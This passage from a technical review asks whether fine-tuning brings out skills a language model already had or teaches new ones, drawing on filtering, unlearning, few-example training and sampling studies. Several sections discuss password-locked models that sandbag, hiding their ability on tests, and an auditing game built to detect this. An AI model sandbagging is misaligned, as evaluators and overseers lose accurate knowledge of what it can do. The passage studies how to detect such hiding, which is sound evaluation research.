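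On four-option questions, where guessing gives 25%, the filtered model kept almost half of the unfiltered model's margin above chance. Some of this remaining margin probably came from cues in the options, because the filtered models scored at about chance in the cloze format, which hides the options. In another experiment, training on deliberately false biology often raised the filtered models' scores. False documents should not teach correct answers, and the researchers suspect they made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit such cues. A filtered model is therefore a cleaner reference on questions without options.

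Filtering also works better for some skills than for others. The filtered models could answer questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so they lacked the facts but could use them when given. The researchers also found that models another team had pretrained on data filtered for toxic content were not consistently harder to fine-tune towards harmful behaviour than unfiltered models. They suggest that such behaviour needs no precise knowledge, whereas scientific facts come from a small share of the documents. Removing examples of a behaviour from the data therefore does not guarantee that the model lacks it.

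### How many tokens a filtered model needs to catch up

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured how much fine-tuning a filtered model needs to match an unfiltered one, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They pretrained models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters after removing the documents with the most medical content, which made up 20% of the tokens. They then fine-tuned each model on PubMed, a collection of biomedical papers, until its loss on held-out PubMed text matched the unfiltered model's.

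Glarou and Jaggi also applied suppression to some of the models, making one update every 50 pretraining updates that raised the model's loss on medical documents. For comparison, they applied the unlearning method RMU to filtered models after pretraining. The table shows how many million PubMed tokens each model needed to catch up.

| Parameters | Filtering only | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering plus suppression |
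|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

The filtered models caught up quickly. The largest needed about 50 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or two to three updates of 20 sequences each. An evaluator applying the rule of thumb would have concluded that medical knowledge was latent in this model, although the filter removes about 99% of medical documents.

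Part of the explanation is that loss on text is a weak measure of knowledge. The largest filtered model's PubMed loss started only 0.21 above the unfiltered model's, and learning the style and vocabulary of medical papers could close a gap that small. Glarou and Jaggi also measured the loss on correct answers to medical questions. The 521-million-parameter filtered model's loss on these answers was 1.37 above the unfiltered model's before fine-tuning, and 1.54 above it when the PubMed loss caught up. The filtered model had learned to predict medical text as well as the unfiltered model without getting better at medical questions.

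The RMU model of the same size started with a loss on the answers 5.35 above the unfiltered model's. After about four updates, the gap had fallen to 1.63, close to that of the model that had only been through filtering. Those updates undid nearly all of the damage from RMU but did not teach the model what the filter had kept out. This single model therefore shows the difference between elicitation and teaching, but only in its scores on questions.

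The filter also missed some documents. If medical documents are about as long as others, the missed 1% would come to roughly 20 million tokens for the largest model, or about 200 times what it later needed from PubMed. A filtered model may therefore have a little medical knowledge to build on, as well as knowledge of neighbouring subjects such as biology.

The 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* are about 3,000 times the 0.10 million here, but the results do not contradict each other. *Deep Ignorance* measured answers to questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured the loss on text, and the models and training recipes also differed. A token count is hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports the measure and the target.

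With suppression, the loss fell gradually during fine-tuning and stayed above the curve for filtering alone. After RMU, it fell steeply and soon approached that curve. The starting loss did not predict how long recovery would take. Glarou and Jaggi compared two 113-million-parameter models trained with suppression. When pretraining and suppression shared the optimiser's running statistics, the initial PubMed loss was 10.99 above the unfiltered model's, and with separate statistics it was 0.47 above. The two models needed almost the same amount of fine-tuning, 1.62 and 1.66 times as much as the model with filtering alone, because nearly all the extra loss disappeared within a few updates.

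A suppressed model is a poor reference for ordinary absence of a skill, because a model that was never trained on a subject has had no training against it. Suppose a model of the largest size needs 0.5 million tokens to reach the target. Its skill would look latent compared with the suppressed model, which needs 2.09 million, but would look taught by fine-tuning compared with the model that was only filtered, which needs 0.10 million. The comparison with the filtered model is fairer.

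### Facts with and without a latent trace

Gekhman and colleagues provide the earlier evidence on individual facts. They asked PaLM 2-S, a pretrained Google model, questions such as where a place is located. They put each question into ten prompts with worked examples, and for each prompt recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples. They labelled a fact unknown if none of these 170 answers was right. They then fine-tuned the model on about 6,000 questions at a time, varying the share of unknown facts.

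Gekhman and colleagues found that the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy on held-out questions peaked after five to ten epochs, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. After 50 epochs, it had memorised the whole training set, and its held-out accuracy fell further when the set contained more unknown facts. When all the training facts were unknown, accuracy fell from 37.5% at the best stopping point to 25.8%.

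The "unknown" label held up well, since after fine-tuning the model never scored above 3.2% on unknown facts outside the training set. It scored between 6.5% and 17.2% on facts it had produced only in random samples, never as its most likely answer. Training on thousands of examples about other facts therefore brought out fewer than a fifth of the facts in this second group. A low plateau on a test of facts may mean that much of the knowledge remains hidden.

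*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports a similar pattern when fine-tuning introduces new individuals. The model learns about them slowly, while its performance on people it learned about in pretraining drops quickly. The paper's explanation is that the model starts with confident wrong answers about the new people, and training has to undo that confidence first. A drop in unrelated knowledge during fine-tuning may therefore mean that the training set is teaching new facts, although other problems with the training setup could also cause it.

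In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) tracked how Llama 3.1 8B learned individual facts as they fine-tuned it on 800 pairs from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalogue that gives each medical sign or symptom a code. The model recalled 2.8% of the codes before training and had learned 71.9% after 20 epochs. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi counted a fact as having a latent trace if the untrained model gave the right code at least once in 50 random samples. Because the catalogue has nearly 19,000 concepts, 50 random guesses would include the right code about 0.3% of the time.

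| | Latent trace | No latent trace |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest learning | 21.1 points per epoch, at epoch 2 | 9.7 points per epoch, at epoch 4 |
| Average time to learn a fact | 2.9 epochs | 11.4 epochs |
| Levelling off | By about epoch 10 | Still learning at epoch 20 |
| Learned by epoch 20 | 98.4% | 69.7% |

The paper summarises the difference with a hazard ratio of 2.6. Among facts the model has not yet learned at a given point in training, it learns those with a latent trace at 2.6 times the rate of those without. The estimate adjusts for how common the terms and codes are in the medical literature. The paper's detailed results give a ratio of 2.72, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.98 to 3.73.

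If the ratio were constant, the share of latent facts still unlearned would equal the share of other facts still unlearned, raised to the power of 2.6. At epoch 20, the model had not learned 30.3% of the facts without a trace, which predicts 4.5% for the latent ones, but the actual figure was 1.6%. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's tests confirm that the ratio changed during training, so 2.6 is an average over the 20 epochs. The raw shares are also not adjusted for how common the facts were.

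A factor of 2.6 is small for telling elicitation from teaching. Two curves of the same shape, one rising 2.6 times faster, would be only about 1.4 doublings apart on a logarithmic axis, and an evaluator who had only one of them could not tell whether it showed elicitation or teaching. The averages also imply that only about 60 of the 800 facts had a latent trace, so the overall curve mostly follows the other facts and barely shows the early jump for the latent ones.

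The horizontal axis also counts epochs, not distinct examples. Each fact appeared in five wordings per epoch, so by epoch 10 the model had seen every fact 50 times. The test used the training facts and counted each one as learned the first time the model got it right. The curves therefore measure how fast the model memorised the facts, and an evaluator cannot read an n90 from them.

A second experiment by Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi did use held-out facts. They trained the model on 400 codes from the Gene Ontology, a similar catalogue for genes, and tested it on 379 others that it had got wrong at first. Over 20 epochs, it produced the right code for 22 of them, or 5.8%, typically by epoch 3. The successes were concentrated among the 40 or so facts with a latent trace. The curve for the rest was almost flat.

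Because the codes are essentially arbitrary, gains on held-out items point to elicitation once the evaluator has ruled out guessing and format learning, as in Deeb and Roger's tests on unrelated facts. Teaching can produce steady gains with each doubling of the training data only when the training and test items overlap or share something the model can learn, as in the 200-word example.

### Taught skills that jump

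The earlier calculation with 200 items showed that a taught skill can improve suddenly if it works only when every part is in place, and real networks can behave this way too.

In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on ten tasks, including binary addition, multiplication and searching a network of connected points. They carried out 18,544 training runs, none of which repeated an example. On six of the tasks, the best loss barely improved over a wide range of computing budgets and then dropped sharply. The loss for addition stayed roughly constant before falling to nearly zero, while the loss for multiplication declined gradually before falling steeply.

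The pattern remained when model size was fixed and only dataset size varied, and it then appeared in some additional tasks. That setup is close to a learning curve, although runs with more data also had more training. The jumps appeared in the loss, so all-or-nothing scoring does not explain them.

Naidu and colleagues then looked for intermediate steps inside the models. To add two numbers, for example, a model has to keep track of the digit it carries from one column to the next. They trained simple classifiers to read such values from the models' internal activity and could read some of them, which they call quiet features, before the loss began to fall. To test whether the models used these features, they removed the direction in the activity that represented the carry. Compared with removing a random direction, this cut accuracy by 41 points on 16-bit addition and by 75 points on 64-bit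 addition. Removing another quiet feature, the next digit of the first number, made no difference on 16-bit addition.

A flat curve can therefore hide real progress. EDL per example would also stay near zero during the flat stretch.

This jump differs from the one that elicitation produces mainly in its timing. For example, two models could both start at 20% and finish at 72%.

| Training examples | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
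|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early jump | 55 | 68 | 71 | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| Late jump | 20 | 20 | 21 | 21 | 24 | 72 |

The early curve rises with the first few examples and then stays flat. The late curve is flat from 4 to 1,024 examples and then rises by 48 points. An evaluator who stopped at 1,024 examples might conclude that fine-tuning could not produce the skill, and one who tested only 1,024 and 4,096 would see a sudden jump but miss the long flat stretch before it. The position of the jump also depends on the problem. In Naidu and colleagues' experiments, longer additions needed more computing power before the loss dropped, but the curve kept its shape.

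Some early jumps may be the last stage of learning a skill that pretraining had nearly completed. A model might have formed most of the internal steps for a task but still fail it under every reasonable prompt. A few examples could then supply the last step, and the score would jump as if the model had already had the skill. Donoway and colleagues' intervention is consistent with this, since teaching a related skill first greatly reduced the information needed for the target task. Naidu and colleagues trained from scratch and did not test fine-tuning, so their work does not show how often this happens in pretrained language models.

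### Matching the control

An evaluator can make the comparison more direct by giving the same examples to the model in question and to a control that never had the skill. Mandal and Gottwald (2025) did this in *UNO* with image-generating models. They made one model unlearn the digit 1 from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and another unlearn male faces from CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. Their controls were trained from the start on only the remaining images.

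They then fine-tuned each model on 20 of the removed images for 50 updates and measured how much more often it generated images of that kind. The score is this increase divided by the control's increase. A score above 1 means the unlearned model recovered faster than a model that had never had the ability.

On faces, the four unlearning methods tested scored between 1.33 and 1.53, which suggests that the models still held information about male faces. On digits, six methods scored between 0 and 0.32. The control had never seen the digit 1, so an unlearned model that scored below 1 could not have known less about the digit than the control did, and something else must have slowed it down.

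The model that scored 0 did so because gradient ascent, which raises the loss on unwanted data, had damaged it so badly that its images were unrecognisable. Four of the other models still produced good digits and scored between 0.26 and 0.29, so general damage does not explain their slow recovery. Unlearning may have left them in a state that is harder to train out of, much as suppression did in Glarou and Jaggi's models, so slow recovery does not prove that the ability is gone.

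Mandal and Gottwald ran each attack once and generated 128 images per measurement, so each share has a standard error of up to about 4 percentage points. The differences between methods on the same dataset may be noise, but the difference between the two datasets is much larger. An evaluator who tested only one dataset could easily have drawn the wrong general conclusion about these methods.

The control has to match the model in everything except the skill, because other differences can change the speed of learning. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, changing only the optimiser used for pretraining and fine-tuning roughly doubled the number of PubMed tokens the smallest filtered model needed, from 0.13 million with Muon to 0.27 million with the more common AdamW. The control should also match the model in size, amount of pretraining, related knowledge and starting score.

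Few evaluators can afford to pretrain a matching control. The pretraining runs for *Deep Ignorance* used a computing contract worth $476,000, for models far smaller than today's strongest. The researchers released their filtered and unfiltered models, so evaluators can try a new test on that pair before relying on it elsewhere. For facts, the model under test can serve as its own control. The evaluator can write questions about events later than the model's pretraining data, in the same format as the main test, and fine-tune a fresh copy on them. This control has exactly the same architecture, size and training history, but it provides little evidence about skills that depend on rules or practice.

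## Large gains from few examples in reasoning and instruction following

Researchers know whether a locked or filtered model had the skill before fine-tuning, because they either hid the skill or kept it out of pretraining. Most evaluators have an ordinary model instead. When its score rises after fine-tuning on some examples, they have to judge from the learning curve whether the training unlocked the skill or taught it.

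Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data*, showed how much learning curves differ within one family of models. They fine-tuned LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters on maths solutions, programming tasks and ShareGPT, a set of about 86,000 conversations with chatbots. They used 1/256, 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 or all of each dataset. General helpfulness, as graded by GPT-4, emerged with between about 340 and 1,300 conversations and improved slowly after that. Maths scores kept rising with more data at every model size. Programming scores were irregular in the two smaller models and close to log-linear in the largest.

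Under the rule of thumb, helpfulness would count as latent and maths as taught. But every run lasted three epochs with batches of 16, so the model got only about 63 updates from the smallest conversation set and about 252 from the next. With more updates, the jump might have come with fewer examples. The maths set also contained several solutions to the same problem, so the larger runs added fewer new problems than their row counts suggest.

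Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) studied only maths in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned LLaMA and Llama 2 models on between 1/32 and all of the roughly 7,500 training problems in GSM8K, and found that accuracy rose by about the same amount each time the training data doubled. This pattern was stable over the four largest training sets, which span only three doublings. Stronger models gained less per doubling, and Yuan and colleagues suggest that these models had already learned more of the skill in pretraining.

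Stronger models also needed more data before fine-tuning beat a prompt with eight worked examples. This makes a steady rise in score weaker evidence that fine-tuning teaches a new skill, because gains below the model's prompted score only recover a skill it has already shown. LLaMA-33B scored 35.6% with the prompt and 54.6% after fine-tuning on the whole training set, so at most the last 19 points could reflect a new skill.

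Later experiments trained models on reasoning traces, the step-by-step working a model writes before its answer, and found other learning-curve shapes. He, Shafique and colleagues (2025), in *The Valley of Code Reasoning*, trained two small models on a stronger model's traces for competitive programming. As the amount of data grew, scores fell at first, then rose faster than a log-linear curve. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) instead reports a plateau, with a 32-billion-parameter model doing about as well with 7,000 traces as with 17,000.

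### A thousand conversations

The best-known plateau comes from *LIMA*, in which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA-65B on 1,000 carefully chosen or handwritten prompts and answers, about 750,000 tokens in total. Human judges found the model's answers as good as GPT-4's or better on 43% of test prompts, and tended to prefer them to those of a same-sized model trained on 52,000 examples. Zhou, Liu and colleagues proposed that models learn almost all their knowledge in pretraining, the claim that Vergara-Browne and colleagues later examined.

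Zhou and colleagues measured a learning curve on a 7-billion-parameter version, with ChatGPT grading the answers from 1 to 6. Increasing the data up to sixteenfold did not improve the grade, while removing the quality filters lowered it by half a point. Every dataset size they tried lies on the plateau, so the curve puts an upper limit on n90 but does not show how performance rises before the plateau.

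A smaller experiment measured the gain from adding a few examples. The 1,000 training examples contained no multi-turn conversations, and in ten live chats 45.2% of the model's replies were excellent. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 dialogues to the training set, that share rose to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Thirty dialogues could not contain the general knowledge behind those replies, so it must have come from pretraining. The dialogues did teach or bring out a way of replying, which would count as format learning in most evaluations. This is not an objection for instruction following, because knowing how to choose a suitable tone and layout for a reply is much of the skill.

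### A thousand reasoning traces

*s1* (2025) and *LIMO* (2025) applied the same idea to hard problems. *s1* collected 59,000 problems with reasoning traces from a Gemini model and selected 1,000 for quality, difficulty and diversity. The model trained on those 1,000 scored 50.0% on AIME 2024, a contest of 30 hard problems for American high-school students. It scored 93.0% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and 57.6% on GPQA, a test of advanced science.

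Training on all 59,000 traces took 394 GPU-hours instead of 7 and brought no clear improvement. But the 95% interval for one of the differences runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better, so a sizeable gain is possible. The choice of the 1,000 also matters, because the model did much worse on every benchmark when the researchers trained it on 1,000 traces drawn at random from the same pool. A curve from random draws would therefore have kept rising somewhere between 1,000 and 59,000 traces, while the curve that starts from the selected set looks flat.

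*LIMO* reports a similar result, in which training on 817 problems brought a model to 57.1% on AIME 2024 and 94.8% on MATH500. In one comparison, the model scored 72.8% after this training and 58.3% after training on 114,000 less carefully selected examples. *Input-Time Scaling* (2025) found the opposite on a 32-billion-parameter model, where a training set it labelled low quality beat LIMO's by 7 to 12 points on average, under three kinds of test prompt. Careful selection clearly can help, but nobody can reliably say which examples bring out the most skill. An n90 from selected examples is also not comparable with one from random draws.

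### One training example

Reinforcement learning can work with even less data. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a model the same maths problem repeatedly and rewarded it whenever its final answer matched the reference answer. The table shows MATH500 accuracy for two models with 1.5 billion parameters.

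| Training problems | Qwen2.5-Math (specialised in maths) | Qwen2.5 (general) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.0 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 74.0 | 43.6 |
| 4 | 74.4 | 46.4 |
| 16 | 71.6 | 53.0 |
| 1,209 | 75.2 | 57.2 |

If we treat the largest run as the ceiling, training on one problem closed 97% of the gap for the maths model and 75% for the general one, whose n90 is about 12. Wang and colleagues chose each run's best checkpoint by its test score, which slightly inflates the results in every row after the first.

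Almost every problem tested raised the maths model's score by about 30 points, except one with a wrong stored answer and one that the model almost never solved. A single geometry problem also improved the model's algebra and number theory. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that one well-chosen maths problem improved performance in physics, chemistry and biology.

One of the problems asks for the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. Its text is about 100 tokens long, or roughly 100 bits. The untrained model already gave the stored answer, 12.8, in 6.3% of 128 attempts, so specifying that answer took only about 4 more bits. Choosing the best of about 100 checkpoints adds at most 7 bits. The total of about 111 bits is less than the 208 bits in TinyLoRA's 13 parameters, and it cannot contain methods for solving hundreds of other problems.

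Training can sometimes teach new skills with little outside information. A chess program can become strong from the rules alone by playing itself millions of times, and Wang and colleagues' model made up to about two million attempts. But the model got feedback on only one problem, which it could nearly solve before training, while the chess program gets feedback on every position it reaches.

Much of the gain came from format. Before training, the maths model put its final answer in the required box in only 60% of its MATH500 replies, and up to about 40% of replies trailed off into repeated text. When Wang and colleagues rewarded any readable answer, right or wrong, the score rose from 36.0% to 65.4%. Rewarding only right answers raised it to 72.8%, so about 80% of the gain needed no information about correctness. Even a run with no reward, only a bonus for varied output, reached 63.4% within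 20 steps.

When a second model looked for the right answer anywhere in each of the untrained model's replies, the score stayed at about 36%, so the untrained model was not simply solving problems without boxing its answers. Many replies never reached an answer, which makes this kind of format failure harder to spot than a missing letter.

Other ways of fixing the replies worked nearly as well. An instruction-tuned version of the maths model scored 73.4% before any reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning on the sail problem added only 1.2 points. In a 7-billion-parameter model, putting the sail problem and a worked solution in the prompt raised the score from 51.0% to 75.4%, which is 87% of the gain that reinforcement learning produced. The gain from reinforcement learning would have been much smaller if measured against the best prompt.

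### Twenty-nine traces

*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* compares models of different sizes. Fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Instruct on 29 traces from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, produced substantial gains.

The 7- and 1.5-billion-parameter versions serve as a control. They trained on the same traces but gained little or got worse, despite their lower validation loss. If the traces themselves supplied the skill, these models should have gained too. On this reading, the 32-billion model had learned most of what it needed in pretraining and the traces elicited it, while the smaller models had much less to elicit. The paper concludes more cautiously that reasoning may already be partly latent in larger models.

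A larger model also has more parameters to train, which alone could let it learn more from the same data. To test this, the researchers trained only a rank-1 LoRA adapter, with 0.03% as many parameters as the 32-billion-parameter model, and the model still improved substantially. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (Ward, Riechers and Shai, 2025) gives detailed scores for a similar adapter on the same model, trained on 1,000 R1 traces instead of 29.

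| Benchmark | Before training | Rank-1 adapter | Full fine-tuning | Gap closed by the adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 73% |
| MATH500 | 83.4 | 91.0 | 92.2 | 86% |
| GPQA | 49.0 | 58.1 | 59.1 | 90% |

The adapter has about 10 million parameters, while full fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model changes 700 times as many. If a fully fine-tuned small model fails, a shortage of trainable parameters therefore cannot explain the difference between model sizes. But the adapter could still have learned something new from the 29 traces, because they contain far less than the roughly 20 million bits it can store, at Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of two bits per parameter.

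The same check would be less reliable on the smaller models. *HyperAdapt* (2025) reports that when Qwen2.5-7B was trained on s1's 1,000 traces, a rank-1 LoRA adapter did substantially worse than a different kind of adapter with the same number of parameters. A poor result from a rank-1 adapter could therefore be due to the adapter's shape rather than a missing skill.

### Why the smaller models may have failed

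The smaller versions are an imperfect control because larger models may learn faster from the same examples as well as know more. Dong and colleagues found faster learning in larger models for most amounts of data. Small models might also get worse before they get better, a pattern He and colleagues found. If so, training on 29 traces may have ended during the decline, and only a longer curve could show whether the small models would have recovered.

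Lower loss without better answers could mean that the small models learned to imitate the form of reasoning but not to reason correctly. Longer reasoning helps only if the steps are reliable. If errors are independent and never corrected, a 100-step solution is correct 37% of the time when each step is 99% reliable, and 90% of the time when each is 99.9% reliable. A model that copies the length of R1's traces with less accurate steps may therefore do worse than before fine-tuning.

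Validation loss can also get worse while a model's answers improve. This happened as Zhou and colleagues trained LIMA, so they chose checkpoints by hand using 50 prompts. An evaluator who used loss alone would have stopped training LIMA too early and judged the small Qwen models successful.

### How much 29 traces can contain

Twenty-nine reasoning traces contain a lot of text because each one is long. Ward and colleagues' 1,000 traces total roughly 10 million tokens, or 10,000 each. At that length, 29 traces hold about 290,000 tokens. One trace is about 13 times as long as the average LIMA example, which had 750 tokens. Scale or Reason, a project that compares ways of training small models, puts reasoning traces at 5 to 20 times the length of ordinary instruction data.

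At one bit per token, the 29 traces carry about 290,000 bits, enough to specify the answers to 145,000 four-option questions. Most of those bits describe the wording and arithmetic of particular solutions, which do not help with other problems. EDL gives a tighter bound because it counts only generalizable information. If training lowered the average loss by 0.1 bits per token, the EDL would be at most about 29,000 bits, roughly the information in a long textbook chapter.

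That is too little information to teach competition maths from nothing, and 29 problems cannot cover most of the methods needed for MATH500. But it is more than enough to teach a habit, since advice to check each step, notice contradictions and try another method would fit in a paragraph. The 32-billion-parameter model must therefore have learned most of the mathematics before fine-tuning, but the bound does not show whether the habit of working at length was latent too.

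There is some evidence that fine-tuning strengthened a behaviour the model already had. Wang and colleagues found words such as "recheck" and "rethink" in their maths model's replies before any training, and these became more frequent during training on one example. In Ward and colleagues' adapter, one component responded mainly to the word "Wait", which R1 often writes before reconsidering a step. Ward and colleagues tried to change the model's behaviour by adjusting such components, but the results were inconclusive, so their link to the higher scores remains unproven.

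The number of traces does not reflect the information added by selecting them. Choosing 29 traces from a pool of 59,000 can encode up to about 360 bits, which is small compared with 290,000, but the score gap between s1's selected and random sets shows how much selection can matter. Someone also had to build the pool using a stronger model, and an outsider with neither may need many more examples than the published n90.

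Finally, the pretraining data may have included the test problems or close variants of them. Yuan and colleagues note that GPT-4's pretraining included some GSM8K data, and the AIME problems are on the web with their solutions. Training that helps a model recall a solution elicits memory of that problem, which would not help with a new one. Newer tests offer a partial check. After reinforcement learning on one geometry problem, Wang and colleagues' maths model gained 10 points on AIME 2024 and 6 on AIME 2025, which took place after the model's release. The gain on AIME 2025 therefore cannot come from memory of its problems, and the difference between the two gains could easily be chance, since each contest has 30 problems.

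### Sampling the untrained model

Li and Liu's idea of accessible support suggests a check that needs no fine-tuning. The evaluator samples the original model many times on each question and looks for correct answers. If these already appear occasionally, a later gain from training counts as elicitation.

If a model gives a correct answer with probability p per attempt, the chance of at least one in N attempts is

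1 − (1 − p)^N

In 128 attempts, an answer that the model gives 1% of the time has a 72% chance of appearing at least once, and one that it gives 0.1% of the time has a 12% chance. If no attempt succeeds, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the model's success rate is below about 2.3%, but can't conclude that it is zero.

Such rare answers can become common abruptly. In Li and Liu's account, reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model multiplies the odds of one reply over another by e^(g/β), where g is the difference in reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the right reply starts out a thousandth as likely as the usual wrong one, and g is 1. With β at 0.2, the trained model picks the right reply over the wrong one about 13% of the time. With β at 0.1, it does so 96% of the time, so the score jumps even though the model could produce both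 replies from the start.

Yuan and colleagues' GSM8K results allow a rough version of the check. For each LLaMA model, they list the accuracy with an eight-example prompt, both for a single answer and for the most common of 100 answers. The last column gives the share of the gain from fine-tuning that this voting achieves without training.

| Parameters | Prompt, one answer | Prompt, vote over 100 answers | Fine-tuned, one answer | Share of the gain |
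|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 11.0 | 18.1 | 35.9 | 29% |
| 13 billion | 17.8 | 29.3 | 43.0 | 46% |
| 33 billion | 35.6 | 53.1 | 54.6 | 92% |

Voting is stricter than looking for any correct answer, because the right answer has to be the most common one. Even so, voting gave the 33-billion-parameter model almost the whole gain that fine-tuning on thousands of problems did, which suggests that fine-tuning mainly made its answers more reliable. For the 7-billion-parameter model, voting gave less than half of the gain from fine-tuning. This fits the 29-trace study's account, in which fine-tuning brings out existing skills and larger models have more to bring out. The evidence is also independent of that study's method, since it involves no traces or adapters.

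Wang and colleagues cite work by Yue and colleagues on models trained with reinforcement learning. When given one attempt per question, these models beat the versions from before that training, but they fell behind as the number of attempts grew. Training had made some correct answers more frequent and others rarer, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it created a broader skill.

A model can also learn from its own correct solutions. Yuan and colleagues sampled 100 solutions per training problem from fine-tuned models, then fine-tuned the original models on the distinct correct ones together with the original data. Accuracy rose from 35.9% to 41.7% for LLaMA-7B but did not improve for the 33-billion-parameter model. When reinforcement learning beats ordinary fine-tuning, Li and Liu recommend a comparison with this kind of training, because the advantage may come from selecting rare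 successes and not from the reward method.

### Where the sampling check fails

The check can give false positives for a skill. Ten random guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 94% of the time. Even on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, 128 random guesses include the right one 12% of the time. An evaluator has to grade the working as well as the answer, or at least show that correct answers appear more often than guessing would produce. A model that memorised a benchmark will also pass, even if it cannot solve new problems.

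Sampling can also miss a skill that a model has, as it would with Greenblatt and colleagues' locked maths model, which almost never solved a problem without its password. Poor prompting has a similar but milder effect. Sampling Wang and colleagues' maths model with its default prompt would have recorded many failures caused by repeated text.

Long tasks cause a different difficulty. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. It will complete the whole task about once in 70,000 attempts, so the check will almost certainly find no successes. If light training raises accuracy on each step to 98%, the model will complete the task 36% of the time. Li and Liu describe a "barrier" to behaviour that depends on such chains, and treat crossing it as closer to creating a capability than eliciting one. An evaluator who tested the steps one at a time would conclude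 that the model already had nearly all of the skill. Whether training created the skill therefore depends on whether the steps or the whole task count as the capability.

The result also depends on the number of samples, since enough of them would produce nearly any answer and make every gain look like elicitation. Li and Liu offer no single way to estimate accessible support, but an evaluator can at least fix the number of samples before looking at the results and report how the share of solved questions changes as that number varies.

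Sampling also needs a way to recognise success. Answers to maths problems and programs with tests can be checked automatically, but a human would have to read hundreds of attempts at each prompt to judge the open-ended replies that LIMA learned to write. For some dangerous skills, such as giving correct instructions for laboratory work, confirming one success could take an expert or an experiment.

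## Turning the curves into a verdict

Every check, including repeated sampling, can miss a skill that a model has or wrongly indicate one it lacks. An evaluator should therefore state the verdict as a probability that the model had the skill before fine-tuning. How much a learning curve should change that probability depends on how often models with the skill produce such a curve, compared with models without it.

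### From reference curves to odds

In an invented example, an evaluator fine-tunes 40 reference models with one recipe. Half have the skill, which someone deliberately hid, and half never had it. The table shows how many reach n90 within 64 examples.

| | n90 within 64 examples | Slower |
|---|---|---|
| 20 models with a hidden skill | 16 | 4 |
| 20 models without the skill | 3 | 17 |
| Likelihood ratio | 5.3 | 0.24 |

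The likelihood ratio is the frequency of a result among models with the skill divided by its frequency among models without it. A fast curve has a ratio of 80% to 15%, or 5.3. Bayes' rule then gives

odds after the curve = odds before the curve × likelihood ratio

If the evaluator starts by giving the model a 30% chance of having the skill, the odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43. A fast curve raises the odds to 2.3, a probability of 70%. A slow curve lowers them to 0.10, a probability of 9%.

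The starting probability has to come from evidence other than the curve, such as repeated sampling of the untrained model or its performance on neighbouring tasks. It has a large effect on the result, because the same fast curve raises a 5% chance to 22% and a 60% chance to 89%. If the evaluator publishes the likelihood ratio, readers who prefer a different starting probability can redo the calculation.

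A single cutoff discards information. Suppose 10 of the 16 fast models with a hidden skill reached n90 within 16 examples, compared with one of the three without it. An n90 of 16 or less then has a likelihood ratio of 10 and raises the 30% chance of a hidden skill to 81%, while an n90 between 17 and 64 has a ratio of 3 and raises it to 56%. The evaluator should fix the bands before fitting the tested model's curve, because it is easy to find a cutoff afterwards that gives the preferred verdict.

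The n90 also has to be computed the same way for every model. The evaluator can measure a locked model's true ceiling by giving it the password, but the tested model has no password, so its ceiling has to be estimated from its own learning curve. The evaluator should estimate the reference models' ceilings from their curves too, even where the true ceilings are known.

### Small or ill-matched reference sets

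With 20 models in each set, the 95% interval for the ratio of 5.3 runs from about 1.8 to 15. A fast curve raises the 30% chance to between 44% and 87%, and a slow one lowers it to between 4% and 20%. Smaller sets can produce absurd results. If all four hidden-skill models were fast and none of four others was, the ratio would be infinite and a single fast curve would prove the skill. Adding one model to each cell of the table avoids this, giving 5/6 against 1/6, a ratio of 5. In the larger example, the same correction lowers the ratio from 5.3 to 4.3 and the final probability from 70% to 65%.

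Twenty locked copies of one base model also provide much weaker evidence than twenty separate models, because the copies share whatever makes that base model quick or slow to unlock.

Poorly matched references are harder to correct for. Greenblatt and colleagues suspect that their locked skills are easier to bring out than natural ones. If only half of natural latent skills produced fast curves, instead of 80%, a slow curve would leave the probability at 20% instead of 9%. The reference models without the skill can also be poorly matched. Suppose they had to learn hundreds of facts, while the tested skill is a short rule that half of models without the skill would learn within 64 examples. A fast curve would then raise the probability only to 41%.

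Evaluators have had few references to work with, as a blind test on large models shows. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team built five models for another to examine. Two of the models were password-locked to sandbag, or hide their ability, on some tests. The examiners could train on up to 16 demonstrations per test, enough for a short learning curve. They used only one, expecting it to unlock the sandbagging models while barely improving the others.

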